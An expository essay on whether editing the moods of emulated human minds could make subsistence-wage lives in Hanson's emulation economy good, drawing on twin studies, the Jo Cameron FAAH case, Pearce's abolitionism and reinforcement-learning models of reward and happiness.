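# Editing the moods of emulated minds to make subsistence lives good

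## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers write about the prospect because software is easy to copy. A world that could copy skilled workers at will might pay nearly all of them a subsistence wage, which only just covers the hardware and energy needed to keep them running. One proposed remedy is to leave wages alone and edit the emulations' moods directly, so that their lives are pleasant even though they are poor and busy. The idea belongs to the philosophy of well-being, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

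### Brain emulation and how far it has got

To make an emulation, neuroscientists would scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, work out mathematically how each type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs, and combine the scan and the cell models into a model of the whole brain. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting a program to a new machine. An engineer who knows the program's language can port it without understanding what the program does. Similarly, someone could own a working emulation and have little idea which parts of it make it cheerful.

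The technology is a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with each neuron distinct. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals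 such as dopamine and serotonin adjust how whole circuits behave, and this is a large omission for studying mood. Hanson guessed in 1994 that models which got the hormonal regulation of emotion slightly wrong would go mad or attempt suicide.

*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes the largest whole-brain map so far. It has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Hobbyists soon connected the fly map to video games, and some people worried online about the torture of virtual flies. Patrick Mineault answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but it lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties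 of each cell, so anyone running a simulation has to guess or fit them.

### Why free copying would push wages down

Hanson's argument starts with a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch with her skills. She will plausibly agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a donor, because it can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. So there is some lowest income at which she would agree, and she has reason to keep making copies while lawyers earn more than that. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and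 pushes the wage down towards her threshold.

A refusal by most lawyers to have their copies work for low wages would make little difference. A copy of a trained lawyer needs no childhood or law school, so copies of a few willing lawyers can fill the whole profession. If there are enough of these willing lawyers that they cannot collude to keep wages up, the wage falls to near the lowest that any one of them will accept.

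That lowest wage might still be comfortable, since few people today would agree to work for bare subsistence. Hanson replies that emulated workers would come to differ from people today, because those who accept the least would be copied the most, and investors who want their loans repaid would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". After enough rounds of this, most workers would descend from someone who valued life even when it was hard. Wages would stop falling when a lower wage would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could no longer earn even that wage. Hanson therefore expects emulations to lose the "frills" that don't add enough long-run productivity to cover their cost, rather than to become as poor as possible. Whether good moods add enough to be kept is an open question.

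In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview, Hanson split the resulting wage into parts. In symbols, for a given type of job:

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* is the number of copies who share that training, and *p* is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. With a million copies of one trained lawyer, *T*/*n* is close to zero. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) roughly estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful "mind tweaks" exist (small changes to a running emulation, like very precise drugs). Extra pay for talent mostly disappears too, because the best lawyer in the world costs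 no more to copy than a mediocre one.

Hanson states some of the argument's weak points. In a passage from the book that Econlib reprinted, he assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. A government could undermine either assumption with a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Hanson thinks places that did this would lose out to less scrupulous ones, and that businesses would evade the rules with hidden copies, so an effective limit would need global coordination and a lot of surveillance. This is a better reason to think regulation would be hard than to think it would fail.

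Rising productivity might also hold wages up for a time. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* allows for this in the parallel case of humans competing with AI, though it expects scarce land and energy to push wages down in the long run. Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive before human-level AI has aged worse than his other premises. In the io9 interview, he estimated that human-level AI was two to four centuries away in most areas, based on what veteran researchers had told him. Progress since then has been far faster. If software that isn't copied from a brain can do the same work for less, emulations may find few jobs at any wage.

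### What a subsistence worker would have and lack

This poverty would look little like historical poverty. Hanson points out that an emulation need never feel physical hunger, pain or sickness, and that beautiful virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the emulated brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, imagines emulations working in mountaintop palaces or on a lagoon beach, with the temperature just right and no insects. Workplace scenery must not distract them, but it can still be luxurious.

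Hanson expects workers to have little free time, with perhaps 12 hours of work in each subjective day, meaning a day as the emulation experiences it, however fast the hardware runs. Many copies would exist for a day or less. An emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses 24 hours of hardware time to deliver eight hours of work, while a copy that works eight hours and then ends uses only eight. This saves two thirds of the hardware cost, so Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, often on tasks that last about an hour. He thinks they would see ending as something like forgetting an afternoon, and that people who could not see it that way would rarely volunteer.

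Slow retirement is the alternative to deletion. *Book Review*, an essay about *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100 and the emulation has saved $10. A bond that pays 1% would yield ten cents a year, enough to run the emulation indefinitely at a thousandth of normal speed. The retiree would experience about one week every twenty years and have to hope that no war or revolution destroys the hardware. Working emulations also have to worry about theft, because someone who steals a copy can torture it for its secrets or enslave it.

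Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist, but Bostrom is much less sure. He compares the bad case to running on a steep treadmill when the next break is death, 49 years away. He claims only that we can't rule out an emulation economy like that.

### Some terms for how a life feels

*Affect* covers moods, emotions, and the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience generally. Irritation in a traffic jam and vague good humour on a sunny morning are both examples. *Hedonic tone* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is for whoever has it. The same song can have a high hedonic tone on first hearing and a low one by the fiftieth.

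The *hedonic set point* is the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Someone who gets a pay rise, for example, feels elated for a few weeks and is then about as cheerful as before. Emulations who kept this human trait might soon stop noticing the mountaintop palace, though they might also get used to the 12-hour days.

The *zero point* is the level of hedonic tone that divides good experience from bad. Waiting for a bus in mild weather with nothing much on one's mind may be close to it, and a dull toothache is below it. A person's set point can be on either side of the zero point, and surveys do not establish which side most people are on. Bostrom cites studies in which people report how often they have recently felt various good and bad states, and the average is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is encouraging, but the middle of the questionnaire's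 scale need not match the zero point. With billions of near-identical workers, a small error in locating the zero point could mean that a world that seems good is actually bad.

*Wanting* is the drive to pursue something, and *liking* is the pleasure of having it. They usually occur together, but a person can keep scrolling on a phone at one in the morning without enjoying it, and a reluctant swimmer can enjoy the water once in it. An engineer could in principle edit either one, and an employer who cares only about effort might find it useful to edit only the wanting.

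### Changing the feeling instead of the conditions

Employers could influence the mood of their emulations without editing them, by choosing whom to copy and when. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, says that digital workers may be much like slaves and that selection may favour those who like it. As an example of timing, the Slate Star Codex essay describes an emulation who spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, all of which remember a life of constant holiday, then works them for 24 hours and deletes them.

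Bostrom expects that engineers could easily reset an emulation's hedonic tone, using software that had the effect of a drug or brain operation. If so, its outward conditions would not settle how it feels, so nobody could work that out by imagining themselves in its place. Bostrom meant this as a caution about forecasting, but the proposal is to make such edits deliberately, so that subsistence lives are good. One version raises the set point, which shifts the whole range of a worker's moods upwards, though a bad day might still fall below neutral. Another removes every feeling below neutral, as the philosopher David Pearce has long proposed for humans and other animals. A narrower version makes workers like the work itself and leaves their other feelings alone. All of them would be cheap, because a mood setting, once found, is copied with the rest of the file, whereas higher wages cost an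 employer money for every copy. If happier workers were less productive, though, the employer would lose some of that saving in output.

Whether anyone could make such an edit is a question for neuroscience and engineering. Bostrom asserts that it would be easy but gives no mechanism, while Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that brains remain poorly understood and that only a limited set of tweaks is useful. Who would choose the setting depends on markets and law. In the unregulated economy that Bostrom describes, the owners of capital would choose it. Whether the result would be a good life is an ethical question, and it would stay open even if the tool worked perfectly and workers chose their own settings. Bostrom grants that an outcome in which every worker was constantly pleased might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds.

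### The assumption that emulations feel anything

The proposal assumes that emulations are conscious. If they are not, no emulation suffers on a subsistence wage, and editing an emulation's mood changes only its behaviour. Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an emulation could "feel anything at all". He added that it must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original person. This rules out behaviour as a test of whether it feels, though that would be the most obvious one. An emulation would argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could, whether or not it was conscious.

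The usual case for assuming that an emulation is conscious is that a strict emulation reproduces the causal processes that lead a person to wince and complain. If experience depends on those processes and not on the material that carries them out, the emulation has it too. The main doubt is that a computer could run every step of the model and feel nothing, much as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the issue aside, and a wiring map is unlikely to resolve it.

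Pearce is among those who doubt that emulations would be conscious. He has argued that a conscious mind binds colours, sounds and feelings into a single experience, and that a classical digital computer cannot do this whatever program it runs. On his view, a workforce of emulations would have no suffering for his programme to remove. Bostrom worries that even if the first emulations are conscious, competition could reward one modification after another until their successors no longer resemble human minds and might not be conscious at all.

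## Could an emulation's mood be edited cheaply and precisely?

If emulations have feelings, whatever makes one cheerful or miserable is somewhere among the numbers that make up its brain model. An engineer can overwrite any of those numbers, but it is hard to know which ones to change and what else the edit would affect.

### What an engineer would change

Neuromodulators are the obvious place to start. Besides dopamine and serotonin, they include the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. A detailed model would track how fast cells release each chemical and how fast the brain clears it away. If cells release it at a steady rate *s*, and the brain clears a fixed fraction *k* of it per second, then its concentration *C* changes as

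d*C*/d*t* = *s* − *kC*

and settles at *C* = *s*/*k*. Halving *k* doubles the level. Prozac works in roughly this way, by slowing the removal of serotonin from the gaps between cells. An engineer could also leave the level alone and make the receptors more sensitive (the proteins with which a cell detects the chemical), so that the same amount has a larger effect.

A more local edit would raise activity in the small regions that generate pleasure. Researchers have found patches of about a cubic millimetre in rat brains where an opioid injection makes the animal react to sugar as if it tasted better. Doctors have also used electrodes to produce pleasure in a few people. Nobody has mapped the human versions of these patches in the detail an edit would need.

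Pain is a simpler target. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the philosopher Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail, until someone shows that the emulation feels nothing. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggested giving emulated animals "virtual painkillers" or leaving the pain systems out of the model. An article carried by MacSurfer quotes his view that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer can omit the signals that correspond to pain.

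That seems right for pain that starts in the body. Its signals enter the brain by known routes, and an emulation has only a virtual body, whose output the programmer controls. Pain that the brain generates itself, such as phantom limb pain, would need more work. But Hanson already assumes that emulations need not feel physical pain, and the workers in his economy are more likely to suffer from boredom, loneliness or dread of being deleted. These feelings don't enter the brain through a bundle of nerves, so they can't be blocked by cutting one.

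### Twin studies of the set point

The best-known evidence that people differ biologically in their usual mood comes from twins. *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) reports well-being questionnaire scores from several thousand middle-aged twins. Income, education, marital status and religious commitment each explained no more than about 3% of the variance (the spread in people's scores). Identical twins share all their genes, and their scores correlated at 0.44 if they grew up together and 0.52 if they grew up apart. For fraternal twins, who share about half, the correlations were 0.08 and roughly zero. Lykken and Tellegen therefore linked 44% to 52% of the variance to genetic differences. They also retested smaller groups up to ten years later to separate lasting differences from passing ones, and estimated that genes account for nearly 80% of the variance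 in the lasting differences.

Lasting genetic differences explain much less than 80% of the variation in wellbeing at any one time. In *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen (2026) followed 2,879 young Norwegian twins through three surveys, asking them to rate their lives from 1 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). The stable part made up about 40% of the variance, and genes explained 81% of that part, so lasting genetic differences explained about a third of the variance at any one time (0.40 × 0.81 = 0.32). The other 60% of the variance came and went, though some of that is measurement error. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, pooled studies of about 56,000 people and got a total heritability (the share of variance due to genes) of 36%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* reports another pooled estimate,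 40%, with large differences between cultures and age groups.

Set points can also move. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe the classical theory, on which the set point is mostly inherited and no change in well-being lasts. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, argued that this theory needs revising because some people's set points change after a major event and one person may have several set points. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that researchers have found lasting changes after events such as unemployment and marriage. Lykken (1997), in *Happy is as Happy Does*, had already softened his own message, writing that people need not let their "genetic steersman" have his way. He recommended fighting depression, fear and irritability and regularly doing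 a variety of constructive activities.

Normal brains have different mood set points, and many people at the cheerful end hold down jobs, which is encouraging for mood editing. But the twin studies do not identify what in the brain causes the difference, and DNA hasn't helped much so far. *Building machine learning prediction models for well-being* tested whether polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many known genetic variants, could predict the well-being of Dutch adults. The scores explained none of the variance among people whose data were not used to train the model. Reports on personality, optimism, social support and similar factors explained 70%, but asking people whether they are optimistic is similar to asking whether they are happy.

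So I would not take heritability as evidence that anyone could soon edit a set point.

 It is better evidence for choosing whom to scan, since an employer can copy a cheerful person without knowing why that person is cheerful.

### Jo Cameron

One woman's genes come closer to showing what could be changed to edit mood. The National's *Scientists discover why Scottish woman feels no pain or fear* (2023) reports that Jo Cameron learned of her condition at 65, when doctors treating her hip found severe joint damage that had never hurt. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a later hand operation that is normally painful. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, and very hot chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires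 for anxiety and depression, and said that she had not panicked even in a recent road accident. She also often forgot words in the middle of a sentence.

The FAAH gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural cannabinoid, as The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit* explains. Cameron has a common variant that makes the enzyme less active, and she also lacks about 8,000 DNA letters in and around the start of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood held 2.0 picomoles of anandamide per millilitre, against an average of 1.2 in four other people. By the equation above, if release is unchanged, she would be clearing it at about 60% of the usual rate. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting a matching stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells roughly halved FAAH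 activity, measured by its RNA. FAAH-OUT normally helps keep FAAH switched on.

Cameron's son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain, which looks like the effect of a smaller dose. The evidence about mood is thinner. Doctors noticed Cameron because she felt no pain, and she might have been cheerful without either genetic change. A score of zero for anxiety and depression shows only that those troubles are absent, and someone with a fairly flat emotional life could also score zero. Two related molecules had roughly tripled in her blood, and Mikaeili and colleagues found a network of genes behaving unusually in her skin cells, so nobody knows which of these changes affect her temperament.

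Companies have tried to get the same effect with drugs, but none of the many FAAH inhibitors they developed over about 20 years had reached the clinic by 2023. One caused a fatal brain syndrome, which researchers later traced to its effects on other targets. An edit to an emulation could avoid that kind of accident, because changing one enzyme's rate in the model doesn't directly affect any other enzyme. A more worrying failure is a trial, cited by Habib and colleagues, in which an FAAH inhibitor altered the patients' natural cannabinoids as intended but did not relieve their arthritic knees. Cameron has had her variants since conception, and her brain may have developed differently because of them. If so, turning down the same enzyme in an adult emulation might do very little.

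Cannabis acts on some of the same receptors as anandamide, and it relaxes some people but makes others anxious or paranoid. *Scientists Identify Brain Cells That May Explain Why Cannabis Triggers Anxiety* (Dockrill, 2026) describes particular brain cells that may be responsible for the anxiety. Unlike a smoker, an engineer editing an emulation could choose which cells to affect, given a map of which ones to leave alone.

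### Tolerance, and why software might avoid it

Someone who takes an opioid every day needs larger and larger doses, because the cells that respond to it become less sensitive. This is tolerance. As a rough model, let the effect on mood be *E* = *rC*, where *C* is the level of the chemical and *r* is the sensitivity of the receptors. Cells lower *r* when the effect is above some target *E*₀, and raise it when the effect is below:

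d*r*/d*t* = −*a*(*rC* − *E*₀)

Here *a* sets how quickly they adjust. If a drug doubles *C*, the effect doubles at first, then returns to *E*₀ as *r* falls to half its old value. When the person stops taking the drug, *C* returns to normal while *r* is still halved, so the effect drops to half of normal and the person goes through withdrawal.

A doctor can mostly change only *C*. An engineer who has found these quantities in an emulation could set *a* to zero, so that the cells never adjust. But brain cells use similar feedback to keep their activity within a workable range, and without it the emulation might have seizures. Raising *E*₀, which is roughly what moving a hedonic set point would mean for a single cell, looks safer because the cells would then adjust to keep the mood at its new level.

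Many of the emulated workers Hanson describes would not need either edit. A copy that starts each morning from the same saved state and ends that evening has little time to build up a tolerance to a mood boost, so an employer could give each day's copy the same boost at full strength.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list boredom and tolerance among the mechanisms that limit human pleasure. On their account, people evolved to feel pleasure and pain where these motivated behaviour that helped them reproduce, so hunger limits the pleasure of eating and repetition dulls most other pleasures. They suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds. Boredom is probably harder to reduce than tolerance in an emulation, because it depends on memory and expectation as well as on receptors. For example, a lawyer who has read hundreds of contracts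 is bored by the next one partly because she remembers the others.

### Hedonic skew and hedonic range

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways a digital mind could feel better than a human. *Hedonic skew* is how much time a mind spends at each level of the existing human scale. An emulation that is content for 90% of its day instead of 60% has a better skew, even if its best moments are no better. *Hedonic range* is how far the scale extends at either end, and a mind with a wider range could feel a bliss that no human brain can produce.

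Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument that a wider range is possible. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, while no meal or mating adds nearly as much to them per second. If the intensity of a feeling tracks how strongly it drives behaviour, natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer without that constraint could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments. They call this more speculative than changing the skew. The argument gives a reason why human pleasures might be weaker than human pains, but it doesn't show how to build stronger ones.

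Their claims are strongest for minds designed from scratch, whereas an emulation copies a human brain, including its limits. They give two reasons why large changes would have greater drawbacks for biological people than for new digital minds: the surgery or drugs might be expensive or impossible, and a radical change might destroy the person's identity or something else the person values. An emulation needs no surgery, but the risk to identity remains. However, a better skew within the human range, without superhuman bliss, would be enough for a subsistence worker if it kept most of the day above the zero point.

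### What software adds

An engineer could confine an edit to one brain region, or to one type of receptor in that region, whereas a swallowed drug spreads through the blood and can cause side effects elsewhere. A single 10 mg dose of morphine, for example, left Cameron vomiting for two days. An emulation has no stomach, but it could still feel sick if a simulated drug reached the part of the brainstem that triggers nausea. A local edit could prevent this by leaving the brainstem unchanged.

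There would be two quick ways to undo an edit. Changing the edited number back takes an instant, but the emulation keeps whatever it learned and whatever habits it formed while the edit was active. Restoring a backup removes those too, along with every other memory formed since the backup. Few people would mind losing their memories of a bad afternoon, but an emulation might prefer to keep its memories of a bad year and live with the consequences.

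The largest advantage may be in testing. Drug trials need many patients because people differ, and a patient who feels better might have recovered anyway. With emulations, a researcher could start two copies from the same saved state, give them identical inputs and random numbers, and edit only one. Any difference between them would be due to the edit. The researcher would still need to repeat the test in other situations and on copies of other people, since an edit that improves one person's mood in one situation may not work elsewhere or for someone else. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that clinicians already hope to use brain emulations to test psychiatric treatments quickly.

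### What it would cost

If research on an edit costs *R*, *N* copies use it, and each copy costs an extra *c* to run because of it, then the cost per copy is

*R*/*N* + *c*

If the research costs $1 billion and there are a trillion copies, the scale of population that *Book Review* describes for Hanson's world, then *R*/*N* is $0.001, or a tenth of a cent per copy. The running cost *c* could be zero, because the program multiplies by a receptor's sensitivity at each time step, and this takes the same amount of computation whether the sensitivity is 1.0 or 1.3. But some simulators do more computation when more cells fire, so an edit that increased firing would raise the hardware bill. An added program that monitored for distress and corrected it would also raise the bill.

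The result holds up fairly well under worse assumptions. Suppose the edit had to be developed separately for each of 1,000 scanned people, at $1 billion each. The total would be $1 trillion, or a dollar per copy. The edit would be expensive only for workers with relatively few copies. For someone with a million copies, it would cost $1,000 per copy. Developers would spend heavily up front anyway. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, expect emulations to need vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so developers would profit by selling them at scale. These figures exclude lost output, which could easily be the largest cost.

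### Why it may be harder than it sounds

Sandberg's case for virtual painkillers, as MacSurfer's article presents it, assumes that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. This assumption is doubtful for mood, because engineers who had ported a brain without understanding it might not know which line of code to change. Zanichelli and colleagues report that inferring what a circuit does from its structure is still an unsolved problem, and that researchers don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If the first working emulations combined serotonin's effects with others across thousands of fitted numbers, engineers would have no separate serotonin setting to adjust.

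Engineers could instead search by trial and error, scoring each edit by some measure, most naturally the emulation's own report of its mood. Sandberg told Live Science that asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain would start to give philosophically relevant information. That is plausible for an unedited emulation, but a search that keeps the edits producing the happiest answers might find one that changes only the answers. Checking sleep, facial expression and choices as well as speech would help, though an edit could in principle alter all of these without changing the feeling.

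The search could also be long. Suppose that 1,000 numbers in the model might affect mood and that each has ten settings worth trying. Testing them one at a time takes 10,000 trials. Testing every pair takes about 50 million, or about 137,000 years of experience at one subjective day per trial. Computers could run the trials in parallel to save calendar time, but someone would have to live through the failures. Bradley and Saad imagine a company tuning an emulation called Emma, built from the scans of thousands of people. After several million years' worth of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. A single person's scan would presumably start in better shape. Averaged over a trillion later copies, 137,000 years is about four seconds each, but the suffering can't be shared among those copies the way a research bill could.

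Precision is also limited because the brain uses the same chemicals for several jobs. Dopamine affects movement and learning as well as motivation, and serotonin affects sleep and appetite as well as mood. Mikaeili and colleagues note that the natural cannabinoid system is involved in stress, learning, memory and development as well as pain. Cameron's forgetfulness may be an example, since mice with raised anandamide also have trouble with short-term memory. An engineer could try to edit only the receptors that matter for mood, but some individual cells may serve both mood and memory, and editing those cells could affect both wherever the engineer made the change.

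These difficulties support Hanson's expectation that only modest mind tweaks would be available at first. Edits to a single number are much quicker to test than combinations, and the early successes would probably resemble good psychiatric drugs with fewer side effects. It is less clear how long that stage would last. Bradley and Saad point out that AI could automate parts of emulation research, and it could presumably automate parts of mood research too, especially once there were emulations to experiment on.

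## Can suffering be removed without losing the signals that guide action?

Even a cheap and precise edit could leave a worker worse off, because bad feelings are often useful. A cook who touches a hot pan pulls away, and a lawyer who feels uneasy about a clause reads it again. If an engineer removed the pain and the unease, something else would have to prompt those actions. David Pearce thinks varying levels of pleasure could do so.

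### The abolitionist project

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposed an "abolitionist project" to end suffering in all sentient life by redesigning the biology that produces it. He expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to complete it over the next thousand years or so, and predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would have a precise date. Like Shulman and Bostrom, he thinks that bad feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. He argues that better conditions can't end suffering without changes to this biology, because people drift back to their set points. He expects that most people would sometimes be bored or depressed even in a new Garden of Eden.

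Pearce wants moods to keep varying with circumstances, rather than stay fixed at the same bliss. A newer abstract of his manifesto, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, describes a motivational system based on "information-sensitive gradients of well-being", in which no experience falls below the zero point. For a lawyer with such a mind, drafting a good contract might feel like falling in love, and botching one might feel like a pleasant afternoon. She would still try to draft good contracts, because that would feel better. Pearce treats wireheading as a separate option that people too easily mistake for the whole programme.

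One objection is that the pleasant afternoon would come to feel like misery to someone used to being in love. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (2020) argued that a life spent between 0 and 2, with a baseline of 1, would feel no different from a life between −1 and 1. In *The End of Suffering*, Power reports Pearce's reply that some people are depressed all their lives. If constant unhappiness is possible without happy spells for contrast, constant happiness should be possible too.

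That is a fair reply about mood, but depressed people often struggle to act, so they are a poor example of guidance by small differences. Chronic pain is a better one. Someone whose back always hurts still shifts in the chair to make it hurt less, and so acts on the difference between two bad states. It would be odd if differences between good states could never guide action in the same way.

### What a constant does to choices

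Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, gives a precise version of Pearce's claim. A reward here is a number that scores how well one step went. The agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, and counts later ones for less. If the discount factor *g* is a number between 0 and 1, the value of a course of action is

*V* = *r*₀ + *gr*₁ + *g*²*r*₂ + …

For now, let the reward at each step stand for the worker's hedonic tone. An engineer raises it by a constant *c* at every step, for ever. The new value is

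*V* + *c*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *V* + *c*/(1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, every value rises by 50. If staying late was worth 12 and going home 15, they are now worth 62 and 65, and the worker still goes home. Daswani and Leike (2015) make the same point in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and add that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice either. So if a worker's task is endless and her worst feeling is −4, adding 5 makes all her feelings pleasant, and the differences between them can still guide her to the same choices.

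### When the task can end

Most jobs end, and the result then depends on what happens to the bonus afterwards. Suppose a job gives no reward on its first step and a reward of 10 on its second, then ends. Before any edit, the job is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and idling forever is worth 0, so the worker does the job.

If we now add a bonus of 5 to every step until the job ends, doing the job right away is worth 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5. Idling forever is worth 50, because the bonus never stops. Idling for one step and then doing the job is worth 5 + 0.9 × 18.5 = 21.65, so even a short delay is better than starting at once. The same is true at every later step, so the worker never finishes. In this example, any bonus above about 1.1 per step has this effect.

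If the bonus continues after the job, finishing is worth 9 + 50 = 59 and is again best by 9.

| | Finish the job | Idle for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 9 | 0 | Finish, by 9 |
| Bonus stops when the job ends | 18.5 | 50 | Idle, by 31.5 |
| Bonus continues afterwards | 59 | 50 | Finish, by 9 |

The same mistake can trap a worker in a task she should abandon. Suppose a task feels like −1 per step. Continuing forever is worth −10 and quitting is worth 0, so she quits. The edit then adds a bonus of 5 per step, so the task feels like +4 and continuing is worth 40. If quitting is still worth 0, she never quits. If she keeps the bonus after quitting, quitting is worth 50, so she quits, as she would have before the edit.

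A raised set point looks safe by this test, because it follows the worker from one job to the next. The exception is a copy made for a single short task. If the owner deletes the copy as soon as it finishes, its good mood ends too, so it has a reason to prolong the task. Deleting it at a fixed time, whatever it has done, would avoid this problem, because every choice would bring the same total mood bonus. A copy of a human may not be so calculating, and Hanson doubts that short-lived copies would much mind ending. Still, people are usually less willing to lose a life that feels good.

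### Other ways to get rid of everything below zero

Besides adding a constant, an engineer could remove suffering by replacing every negative feeling with a neutral one, which is the simplest edit, or by squeezing the whole scale into a narrow band above zero. The table applies all three edits to invented examples of feelings at work.

| | Before | Add 10 | Divide by 10, then add 1 | Replace negatives with 0 |
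|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a serious mistake | −8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Making a small mistake | −2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nothing much happening | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Doing good work | 3 | 13 | 1.3 | 3 |

Replacing the negatives is the worst of these for guidance. The worker still prefers good work, but she has no reason to prefer a small mistake to a serious one, or sitting still to either. Squeezing keeps the order of the feelings but shrinks the gaps between them. If her mood also varies randomly by about half a point, she could easily miss a gap of 0.6 between a serious mistake and a small one, but not the original gap of 6.

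Adding 10 preserves every gap, but it requires a worker who can feel a 13, so it depends on the range of her moods as well as their skew, a distinction Shulman and Bostrom draw. If 10 is the most a human brain can feel, then quiet moments and good work both feel like 10 after the edit, and the worker loses her reason to do good work. An engineer who couldn't widen the range would have to add a smaller constant and leave some suffering in place, or compress the scale and accept a weaker signal. Pearce's full proposal therefore seems to need a wider range than even a cheerful human brain has, but a moderate lift that keeps most of the day above zero doesn't.

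### Does the constant change how anything feels?

The derivation is about choices, and critics have used it to question whether the edit does anything else. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on whether a program's numbers have minus signs. Tomasik in turn quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who says that if a robot with shifted rewards still yells for help when injured, its pain has apparently not gone away.

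This is a good objection to changing the sign of a number in a simple program, where the number only ranks actions. It is less troubling for an emulation, because the brain activity underlying a person's mood also affects her sleep, her facial expressions and how she describes her day. A real change in mood should show up in these even if she makes all the same decisions. But the objection does show that unchanged choices are no evidence of a better mood.

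Daswani and Leike raise a different difficulty, because they don't think that happiness is reward at all. They define an agent's happiness at each step as the difference between how things turned out and how it expected them to turn out:

*H* = *r* + *gV*(next) − *V*(now)

*V*(now) is the future the agent expected before the step, and *V*(next) is the future it expects afterwards. In their example, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but she now expects a much worse future, so she is unhappy. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would barely change what she expected, and she could enjoy the drink.

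Add *c* to every reward, and wait until the agent has learned to expect it. Both values have then risen by *c*/(1 − *g*), so happiness becomes

*H* + *c* + *gc*/(1 − *g*) − *c*/(1 − *g*) = *H* + *c* − *c* = *H*

The constant cancels out once the agent has learned to expect it. With *g* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, the agent is 5 points happier on the first step, when the bonus is a surprise, but eventually no happier than before. In the simplest case, where an agent repeats one activity and corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error, half of the gain is gone after about 69 steps. The happiness from a pay rise fades in much the same way. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however large its rewards are.

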